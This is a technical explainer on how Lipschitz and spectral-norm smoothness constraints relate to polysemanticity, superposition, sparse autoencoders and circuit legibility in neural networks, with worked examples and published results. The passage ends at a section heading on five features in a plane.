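# Do smoothness constraints on internal activations help or hinder mechanistic interpretability?

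## Smoothness, features and the question

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from these activations and the computations linking them.

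A smoothness constraint limits how much a network's activations can change in response to a small change in the input or in an earlier layer's activations. Researchers mostly impose such constraints for reasons other than interpretability, such as making a network harder to fool with slightly altered inputs or keeping its training stable. Whether the constraints also make a network easier to reverse-engineer may depend on what one means by "smooth" and "easier".

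### Gain and the Lipschitz constant

Take a function $f$ that maps one list of numbers to another. Its *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$, where the bars stand for ordinary length. If $K$ is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input was to begin with.

When $f$ simply multiplies its input by a matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the matrix's *spectral norm*: its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch a vector. Consider

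$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other vector is a combination of these two perpendicular vectors, so its stretch is between 1 and 3. For example, (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), which is about 2.24 times as long. The singular values are 3 and 1, and the spectral norm is 3.

Layers in real networks also contain a nonlinearity, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The amount of stretching then depends on the input. The *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, describes the response to tiny changes near one point, and its spectral norm is the *local gain* there. With a ReLU after $W$, both outputs are positive at the input (1, 1), so the Jacobian is $W$ itself and the local gain is 3.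 At (1, −1) the second output is negative, so the ReLU sets it and the Jacobian's second row to zero, which lowers the gain to 2.24. At (−1, −1) both outputs are zero and the gain is 0. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest local gain at any input, in this case 3; *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives the general form of that relation.

The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves this rule and derives the standard result that, because a ReLU has constant 1, the Lipschitz constant of a plain ReLU network is at most the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms. That product is a *Lipschitz bound*, a proven upper limit. It can be far above the true value because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches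 most.

The gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant is partly guesswork, because computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small classifier on points in a plane, where they could check the gap by sampling. The product of layers gave a bound of 389.1. The largest local gain was 144.2 across a million points sampled from the whole plane, and 135.8 across the training points alone. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with about fifty layers, the product bound exceeded the largest gain they measured on real images by about 40 orders of magnitude.

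### Four properties called smoothness

Papers that speak of smooth networks may have any of four properties in mind, and a network can have one without the others.

One is a small Lipschitz bound for the whole network, from input to output. This is the strongest guarantee, because it covers inputs nobody has tried, but it is hard to achieve for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Luo and colleagues note that standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the attention so that a bound existed. Their 145-million-parameter model had a bound of $10^{264}$ by the time it matched an ordinary baseline's 39.4% accuracy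 at predicting text, which is too large to be a useful limit. The bound may also have little to do with what happens inside the network. On one batch of text, the model's largest activation was only 160, against 148,480 for the baseline. This comparison is only a hint about smoothness, because activation size doesn't measure how strongly a network amplifies changes in its input, and the two networks also differed in architecture.

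A network can be smooth as a whole without having small gain in each layer. Suppose a network has two inputs. Its first layer multiplies one by 100 and the other by 0.01, then applies a ReLU, and its second layer multiplies the same two numbers by 0.01 and 100. The factors cancel, so the network only replaces negative inputs with zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Yet each layer has a spectral norm of 100, so the product bound is 10,000. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) describe the symmetry behind this example in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change what the network computes.

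This hardly matters to someone who only cares about outputs, but it matters to an interpretability researcher, who studies the middle of the network. There, a change of 0.1 in one input changes the activations by 10, while the same change in the other input changes them by only 0.001. A constraint on the whole network does not remove this difference in scale.

Conversely, small layer gains guarantee a small overall gain only if each layer's gain is at most 1. Many modern networks are *residual*, meaning that each block adds its output to its input, so the bound for each block is 1 plus the block's own constant. For 48 blocks with a constant of 0.1 each, the joint bound is $1.1^{48}$, or about 97.

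Another form of smoothness is small local gain near the data. A network may be flat around the images or sentences it normally receives and steep in regions that no real input reaches. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its error, targets this property and gives no guarantee elsewhere. Studies summarise local gains in different ways, so their measurements need some care. Khromov and Singh point out that the average over a dataset can be much lower than the maximum. In their plane example, the gain peaked near the boundary between classes, so a network could have low average gain and still be steep where its decisions change.

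Finally, low *curvature* means that the slope changes slowly, whatever its size. The function $100x$ is steep everywhere but has no curvature. The function $0.01\sin(100x)$ never has a slope above 1, but that slope swings from 1 to −1 within about 0.03 units of input, and the second derivative reaches 100. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) separates curvature from steepness by dividing the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, by the norm of the gradient. Without the division, scaling a function down would make it look straighter. In optimisation theory, "smooth" often means low curvature rather than small gain. For example, *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) uses "smoothness" for a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

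### Features and neurons

What an interpreter hopes to find in the activations is *features*: properties of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture or the fact that a sentence is in French. The usual working assumption is that each feature has a direction in activation space. If a layer has $d$ dimensions and represents $m$ features, its activation vector is then

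$$h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_mw_m,$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $w_i$ is its direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the evidence for this picture and the counterexamples to it, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. There isn't an agreed definition of a feature either. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer three candidates and decline to commit to any of them.

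A network would be easy to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer in which a nonlinearity, typically a ReLU, acts on each coordinate separately. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. The residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each block adds its output, has no such operation, so it makes little sense to ask what one of its coordinates means.

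A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to one feature. In practice, most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. Chan also describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of their neuron's variation. This is a rough guide to polysemanticity, because some of the other neurons may track a single property that humans don't have a word for.

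The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so once $m$ exceeds $d$ some feature directions must overlap. Overlap causes *interference*. If one reads off feature $i$ by projecting the activations onto its direction, taking all directions to have length 1, the result is

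$$w_i\cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j.$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $w_i$.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe three features in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, and recovery is perfect. When all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works well for *sparse* features, which are rarely active and so rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues saw superposition appear in their small trained models as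 they made the features sparser.

Polysemanticity is something one observes in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why. The two can come apart. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one on each. Both neurons are monosemantic. Now rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees:

$$w_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1),\qquad w_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,\,1).$$

With either feature active at strength 1, both neurons now have activations of size 0.71, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so projecting onto $w_1$ returns the first feature exactly. Rotating back by 45 degrees restores the original layer. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Features count as superposed if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover all of them to a set accuracy. The rotated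 pair's directions don't overlap, so the features are not superposed even though both neurons are polysemantic.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the same misalignment in layers with as many neurons as features. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose without a deliberate rotation, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Chan adds that polysemanticity can also arise when the network does not represent features as directions, or when its computations involve no recognisable features. It remains unclear how common any of this is in large networks. Chan suspects that superposition accounts for a substantial share of observed polysemanticity, and acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of the alternative in a real model.

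If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, at least some of those neurons must be polysemantic. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when the feature directions don't line up with them. So a training method that produced cleaner neurons might have reduced superposition, or it might only have turned the feature directions back towards the neurons, and we can't determine which by counting clean neurons.

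### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Since neurons make poor units, interpreters often look for feature directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a second, separate network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few pieces from a large stock. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of *latents*, commonly four to eight times as long, most of them zero. Its decoder adds up one fixed direction for each active latent to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$:

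$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|.$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes total latent activity, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets, which encourages the SAE to reconstruct each input from few latents. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions. Designers usually fix their length at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty without becoming any sparser, by halving every latent and doubling every column.

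The *L0* is the average number of active latents per input. Some designs control it directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes the latent when its value is below that threshold.

Latents are imperfect estimates of features. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some latents never activate, and sometimes a specific latent ("short") partly replaces a general one ("starts with S"). Retraining the same SAE from a different random start also often recovers fewer than half of the latents.

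A *circuit* is the set of features or components, and the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. In language models, for example, the induction circuit continues a repeated pattern. One attention head (a unit that selects which earlier words to read from) records, at each word, what the previous word was. A head in a later layer uses those records to find the previous occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch off or alter its parts and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, or remove everything else and see whether the behaviour remains.

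### What "easier to interpret" means

Whether smoothness helps interpretability depends on how it affects polysemanticity, sparsity and circuit legibility. Polysemanticity is how many unrelated features each neuron responds to. Sparsity is how few neurons or latents are active on an input. Circuit legibility is how easily researchers can find the circuit behind a behaviour and confirm that it causes that behaviour.

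Sparsity, monosemanticity and easily described circuits are different properties, and an improvement in one is weak evidence of improvement in the others. A neuron that fires only for poetry and dice is very sparse, because it is inactive nearly all the time, but it is still polysemantic. A neuron that tracked whether a text is in English would be monosemantic but, in most collections of text, almost always active. Monosemantic features may also connect to one another in hundreds of small ways that nobody can follow, while the induction circuit is easy to describe at the level of attention heads without explaining single neurons.

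Smoothness could plausibly help or hurt interpretability. It might help because interference between features gives small changes in the input extra ways to disturb a network. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. If overlap between features makes a network more sensitive, then training it to be less sensitive should reduce interference and produce cleaner neurons and features.

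The concern is that a network with more features than dimensions relies on its nonlinearities to remove weak spurious activations while passing strong real ones. The closer the two are in strength, the more steeply the response has to rise between them. A limit on steepness could then leave the interference unfiltered, or make the network lose some features it could otherwise keep distinct.

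## How a network's internal smoothness is enforced, and what it costs

Researchers usually control a network's smoothness by limiting the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of each weight matrix. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by whether they add a penalty to the training loss, compute constrained weights from free parameters, or change the optimiser's update rule. For interpretability, it is more useful to compare how the methods affect all the singular values. Methods that reach the same spectral norm can leave the smaller singular values very different, and these determine how the layer treats every direction except the one it stretches most.

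### What each method does to the singular values

Suppose a weight matrix has singular values 4, 3 and 0.5, and the target is a spectral norm of 2. Applying each method once gives the following.

| Method | What it does | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (10%) | Shrinks all of them by the same factor | 3.6, 2.7, 0.45 |
| Spectral weight decay (10%) | Shrinks only the largest | 3.6, 3, 0.5 |
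| Spectral normalization | Rescales the whole matrix until the largest meets the target | 2, 1.5, 0.25 |
| Projection to a (scaled) orthogonal matrix | Sets all of them to the target | 2, 2, 2 |
| Spectral hammer | Sets only the largest to the target | 2, 3, 0.5 |
| Spectral hard cap | Lowers those above the target to the target | 2, 2, 0.5 |
| Spectral soft cap (α = 0.02) | Approximates the hard cap with a polynomial | 3.12, 2.76, 0.50 |

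The soft cap replaces each singular value $x$ with $x-\alpha x^3$ and then applies $x+\alpha x^3$ to the result. The cubic terms barely affect small values and pull large ones down. The cap takes little compute because the product $WW^\top W$ cubes every singular value of $W$ without changing the singular vectors, so there is no need to compute the singular values themselves. For their Lipschitz transformers, Newhouse and colleagues choose α at each step so that the cap exactly offsets the largest growth the optimiser could cause.

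The spectral hammer lowers only the largest singular value, so others can stay above the target. In the example, the second singular value was 3, so the matrix still has a spectral norm of 3 afterwards. Newhouse and colleagues saw the hammer fail to hold its target when they combined it with an optimiser that can raise many singular values in one step.

Penalties give weaker control. Brau and colleagues describe one that adds $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the loss, which pulls every singular value of $W$ towards 1. Because the penalty competes with the task loss, training can stop with some singular values still above 1.

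Even spectral normalization can leave a matrix's norm slightly above its target. Computing a spectral norm exactly is slow, so most implementations estimate it by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the most-stretched direction dominates. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early means dividing by too small a number, which leaves the matrix too large. Newhouse and colleagues used two iterations, and their weights exceeded the target by around 10%.

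### Why Muon gives weight decay a ceiling

Weight decay caps the spectral norm when the optimiser is Muon, which sets all the singular values of each update to about the same size. With a learning rate of η, the update's spectral norm is η. Weight decay doesn't cap the norm by itself, because a large update can outweigh the shrinkage.

Let $w$ be the spectral norm of a weight matrix. Weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies it by $1-\lambda\eta$, and the update adds at most η, since the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. So the largest norm that can sustain itself satisfies

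$$w = w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta,$$

which simplifies to $w = 1/\lambda$. The learning rate cancels and only affects how fast a matrix that starts above the ceiling comes down. Its excess over $1/\lambda$ shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\lambda\eta$ per step. If λ is 0.1 and η is 0.02, the ceiling is 10, and a matrix that starts with a norm of 30 is at 12.7 or less after 1,000 steps. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that a matrix inside the ceiling never leaves it. They also show that, under standard assumptions, Muon with weight decay converges to points that meet the optimality conditions for minimising the loss subject to $\|W\|\le 1/\lambda$.

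The same argument gives a much weaker bound on the spectral norm when an optimiser limits each entry of the update separately. *LionMuon* (2026) contrasts Muon with Lion, which changes every entry by exactly η. Weight decay then keeps each entry of the matrix below $1/\lambda$, but a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with every entry at that limit has a spectral norm of $1{,}000/\lambda$. AdamW, long the usual optimiser for language models, also scales entries separately.

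It would be a mistake to assume that Muon's weights settle at $1/\lambda$. To get there, every update would have to push in the direction in which the matrix is already largest. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, works out the case in which updates are independent of the weights, so that squared sizes add instead of sizes. If $S$ is the sum of the squared singular values of the weights and $C$ is the same sum for an update before scaling by η, the steady state satisfies

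$$S=(1-\lambda\eta)^2S+\eta^2C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S\approx\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}.$$

For Muon, $C$ is the number of singular values, so a typical singular value of the weights is $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, or 0.32 with the settings above. Momentum, the averaging of recent gradients, raises this value by making successive updates more alike. With a common setting, in which each new gradient gets a weight of 0.1, Chou's formula gives about 1.4, still far below the ceiling of 10. Chou extends the formula to Muon-like updates by analogy, without a proof. The largest singular value will also be somewhat above the typical one. Even so, it seems unsafe to infer a layer's gain from λ without measuring it.

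### How bounds grow with depth

The layers' spectral norms multiply, so small differences in each layer's norm become large differences in the whole network's bound. If each layer of a ten-layer network should have a norm of 1 but exceeds it by 10%, the network's bound is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, instead of 1. If each layer has a norm of 2, the bound is 1,024.

Residual connections add to the problem. A plain residual block, $x+f(x)$, can double every change in its input even if its branch $f$ is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This happens when $f$ copies its input, and ten such blocks in a row again multiply the change by 1,024.

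Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average instead. With $N$ residual connections, each computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,f(x),$$

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever $f$ is. *LipsFormer* (2023) leaves $x$ alone and multiplies only the branch by $1/N$. If no branch has a constant above κ, the bound for the whole stack is

$$\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{N}\right)^N\le e^{\kappa}.$$

For κ = 1 this is at most 2.72 at any depth, but for κ = 10 it can be as high as 22,026. The weighting limits how much this value grows with depth, but doesn't keep it small when the branches are steep.

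The weighted average also makes the contributions of early blocks fade. In an ordinary transformer, what an early block writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it, and interpreters rely on this. With 24 averaged connections, each later one multiplies the first block's contribution by 23/24, so only 38% of it is left at the end.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

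Attention is harder to constrain than the matrices and simple nonlinearities discussed so far. It multiplies the activations of each pair of words to get a score, uses softmax to turn each word's scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the words' activations. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

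A case with one number per word is enough to see why. Take three words with activations $t$, $-s$ and $s$, and leave out the learned matrices. The output for the first word is

$$f(t)=\frac{t\,e^{t^2}-s\,e^{-ts}+s\,e^{ts}}{e^{t^2}+e^{-ts}+e^{ts}}.$$

At $t=0$ all three scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the output is the plain average, which is 0. Increasing $t$ slightly shifts weight from $-s$ to $s$, which moves the average more when $s$ is larger. The slope at zero is $(1+2s^2)/3$, which is 1 when $s$ is 1, 67 when $s$ is 10 and 6,667 when $s$ is 100, so no single $K$ bounds the slope for every input.

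Attention's slope grows without limit because its scores are products of activations, so a large activation in one word makes the scores very sensitive to another. Softmax does not cause this. Its own Lipschitz constant is ½, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* reports measured values of up to 0.4999 on GPT-2's attention scores.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model has a finite set of possible inputs, and attention has a finite constant over any bounded set. But that constant depends on how large the activations get. Ordinary transformers limit their size with layer normalization, which rescales each word's activations to a standard size before attention. However, layer normalization's own gain grows without limit as the variance of a word's activations approaches zero. Implementations typically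 add a small number such as $10^{-5}$ to the variance, which caps the gain, but only at about 316.

There are several ways to change attention so that a bound exists:

- Kim and colleagues replace the product of two words' activations with the negative squared distance between them, and use the same learned matrix to project both words. The bound no longer depends on activation size, though it grows with text length, roughly as $\sqrt N\log N$ for $N$ words.
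- *LipsFormer* objects that sharing the matrix hurts performance. It scores words by cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of their activations and not on their lengths, and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.
- Newhouse and colleagues keep the product but divide it by the dimension $d$ where standard attention divides by $\sqrt d$. The core operation is then 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. For larger inputs, the bound grows with the product of their sizes. They also remove layer normalization, so only the limits on the weights keep those sizes down.

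*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) changes attention more radically. Its attention layer subtracts η times the weighted average from the word being updated, where η is a step size, and uses the same matrix to score words and to read their values. The layer is then a step of gradient descent on a convex function, which never moves two points further apart if the step is short enough. When each word is a single number, the slope of the update is $1-\eta V$, where $V$ is the variance of the projected words under the attention weights. The variance that made ordinary attention arbitrarily steep now reduces the slope, which stays between −1 and 1 as long as $\eta V$ is at most 2.

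This guarantee covers changes to the word being updated while the rest of the text stays fixed. The effect of changing the rest of the text is also bounded, but that bound may exceed 1. Furuya and colleagues also prove that their transformers can approximate any function that outputs a single number and obeys the same limits, but this doesn't show how well the transformers train.

### What tight bounds cost a language model

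Newhouse and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how enforcing smoothness affects accuracy. They first trained three-layer networks to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, using 1,610 combinations of optimiser, constraint and settings. When the optimiser was Muon, networks constrained by spectral normalization or either of the two spectral caps came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of networks trained with plain weight decay, and had a lower Lipschitz bound.

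Two of these networks both reached about 45% accuracy, but the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8, while the one trained with Muon and a soft cap had a bound of 15.2. So at this scale, a bound 500 times lower came with no visible loss of accuracy. Fooling the network with the lower bound also took larger changes to the image, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the changes grew.

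These bounds measure a vector's size by the root mean square of its entries. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) explains that, under certain assumptions, limiting weight matrices in this norm makes the layers Lipschitz in the same norm. The bounds must be converted before they can be compared with bounds in Euclidean length. For a network that maps 3,072 pixel values to 10 class scores, multiplying by $\sqrt{10/3072}$ converts 15.2 and 7,618.8 to about 0.87 and 435.

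A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time with 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A widely used public baseline has a loss of 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not be carefully tuned.

The drawback appeared when they moved to a model with 145 million parameters and to internet text. The table gives their main results. "Weight limit" is the largest norm they allowed for each matrix.

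| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens (billions) | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, weight limit 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 | 14 |
| Hard cap, weight limit 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 0.7 | 71 |
| Soft cap, weight limit 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 | 292 |
| Normalization, weight limit 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 0.7 | 103 |
| Normalization, weight limit 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 | 160 |
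| Their version of LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 0.7 | 61 |
| Unconstrained, built on the Modula library | none | 37.4% | 0.7 | 1,464 |
| Unconstrained, heavily tuned baseline | none | 39.4% | 0.7 | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much weaker than its accuracy alone suggests. Its loss was 5.05, which is equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely continuations at each step. The tuned baseline's loss was 3.28, equivalent to choosing among about 27. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text.

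The constraints helped keep training stable. The constrained models trained successfully without layer normalization or the other usual safeguards, while the same architecture with no limit on its weights diverged. The constraints may be less responsible for the small activations, since the largest activation entries in the two unconstrained baselines already differ by a factor of 100.

Nearly all of the $10^{264}$ bound must come from attention. Of the model's 24 residual connections, half go to attention and half to *MLP* blocks, each of which is two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. With both matrices at the limit of 16, an MLP block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 227. After the weighting by 1/24, each block multiplies the network's bound by about 10, so the twelve MLP blocks contribute a factor of only about $10^{12}$. Attention contributes far more because its bound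 multiplies together the largest activation sizes that the weights could produce, and those worst-case sizes grow with every layer. The real activations were far smaller on the 393,000 tokens that Newhouse and colleagues checked, so the bound mostly describes activations that never occurred.

No later work seems to have closed this gap. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer with robustness guarantees comparable to those of convolutional image networks. They judged Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to guaranteeing robustness.

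### What tight bounds cost a vision network

Tight bounds work best in image classifiers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters. These networks avoid attention, keep every weight matrix orthogonal throughout training, and mix neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some activations sideways. A product bound is usually loose because one layer amplifies a direction that the next layer shrinks. Orthogonal matrices and shifts preserve length exactly, so they avoid this problem.

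Their best network classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained with additional synthetic images. On ImageNet, which is much harder and has 1,000 classes, their largest network reached 57.0%. Chou trained an ordinary small vision transformer to about 77% on ImageNet. The two models differ in much more than smoothness, but the far smaller model's 20-point lead suggests that the constraint still lowers accuracy substantially.

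The loss of accuracy also depends on how much robustness is required. Hu and colleagues trained a second 2-billion-parameter network to resist changes about seven times larger, and its accuracy was only 41.0%. Both networks have the same Lipschitz bound of 1 but differ in their *margin*, the gap between the score of the winning class and that of the runner-up. A network with bound $L$ and margin $M$ provably keeps its prediction for any change to the input smaller than $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$, so the size of change it is guaranteed to resist depends on both. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network with a margin of 10.2 lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network provably kept its prediction out to 0.24.

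Tight bounds also tend to require a nonlinearity other than ReLU. For example, a ReLU network can compute $|x|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has (1, 1), each with a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both layers' weights by $\sqrt2$ lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes $|x|/2$. Each ReLU outputs zero for half of the input range, and the constrained weights cannot compensate.

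Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks therefore often use activation functions that discard less information. *GroupSort* sorts small groups of activations by size, and Hu and colleagues take the absolute value of some activations and leave the others unchanged. Neither sets negative activations to zero. This matters for interpretability because ReLUs make many neurons exactly inactive on a given input and remove weak interference. If a 1-Lipschitz network had denser activations than an ordinary one, the cause might be the activation function rather than the smoothness. ReLUs remain an option, since Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

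### Comparing the interpretability of smooth and ordinary networks

A loose bound is a poor guide to a network's actual gain. In the language-model table, the network with a bound of $10^{134}$ had smaller peak activations than the one with $10^{110}$. Activation size doesn't measure gain either, but bounds this loose can't be used to rank the networks by smoothness. A bound is also trivial to lower. Dividing a classifier's final outputs by $L$ makes an $L$-Lipschitz network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or hidden activations, so every neuron, feature and circuit before the output stays the same. A study that links interpretability to smoothness needs to measure local gain at the layers it interprets.

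Tight bounds can also make the model worse at its task. A network that never learned about dice can't have a neuron that responds to both poetry and dice. If the 21.2% model had cleaner neurons than the 39.4% model, that might only mean it had learned fewer features.

Comparing networks of equal accuracy helps, but it isn't enough if other things had to change to make them equal. The 145-million-parameter model that matched the baseline had a different form of attention, no layer normalization and four times the training text. The two CIFAR-10 networks with 45% accuracy were trained with different optimisers, which can themselves affect the learned features. A cleaner experiment would keep the architecture, optimiser and data fixed, vary only the limit on the weights, and compare features at equal loss. The CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare results suggest that this is feasible for small models, where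 a low bound does little harm to performance. Newhouse and colleagues trained many suitable networks in their sweeps, but studied their accuracy and robustness, not their features.

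## What a cap on gain does to features that share dimensions

A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions only if it stretches some inputs, and it must stretch them further as the features become more crowded. A cap on the spectral norm therefore limits how many features a layer can hold at full strength. The consequences are easiest to work out in the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. The calculations that follow are elementary algebra, not published results, except where a source is named.

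The model's input $x$ lists the strengths of $m$ features, most of them zero at any one time. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $d$ dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, reads it back:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

The column $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the model represents the feature fully and about 0 if the model doesn't represent it. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. Elhage and colleagues found that a model with five features and two dimensions represented only two features, at right angles, when all the features were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

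### More features per dimension need a larger spectral norm

Write $\|W\|$ for the spectral norm and $\|W\|_F^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of $W$. That sum equals the total of the squared column lengths, and it also equals the total of the squared singular values. Since $W$ has at most $d$ nonzero singular values, and the largest squared value is at least the average,

$$\|W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{d}.$$

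If all $m$ columns have length 1, the right-hand side is $m/d$. Storing 10,000 features at full length in 1,000 dimensions therefore requires a spectral norm of at least $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

$W$ reaches the minimum when its columns are spread so evenly that it has the same singular value in every direction. Mathematicians call this arrangement a *unit-norm tight frame*, and *Subspace Methods for Joint Sparse Recovery* (2010), a signal-processing paper, gives its spectral norm as $\sqrt{m/d}$. According to Shi and colleagues, tight frames also have the smallest possible total squared overlap between unit-length columns, which is $m(m-d)/d$. So the arrangement that needs the least gain also has the least interference by this measure. More generally, a cap on gain limits this interference, because the total squared overlap is at most $m(K^2-1)$ when the columns have length 1 and the spectral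 norm is at most $K$.

Capping the spectral norm of $W$ at 1 keeps $\|W\|_F^2/d$ at or below 1. Elhage and colleagues treat $\|W\|_F^2$ as a rough count of the features a model has learned, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses $\|W\|_F^2/d$ as a baseline measure of superposition. A low value doesn't rule out superposition or show that the model represents fewer features, because the measure falls when columns get shorter as well as when they disappear.

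This also applies less directly to a real network, where $W$ is usually not a weight matrix. The feature directions in a layer depend on all the layers before it, so capping every weight matrix at 1 does not cap $W$ at 1. If $W$ has a spectral norm of 3.2 in one layer, an orthogonal weight matrix, whose own norm is 1, passes the features to the next layer just as crowded. The toy model is closest to a language model's embedding and output layers, which have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*).

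### Five features in a plane

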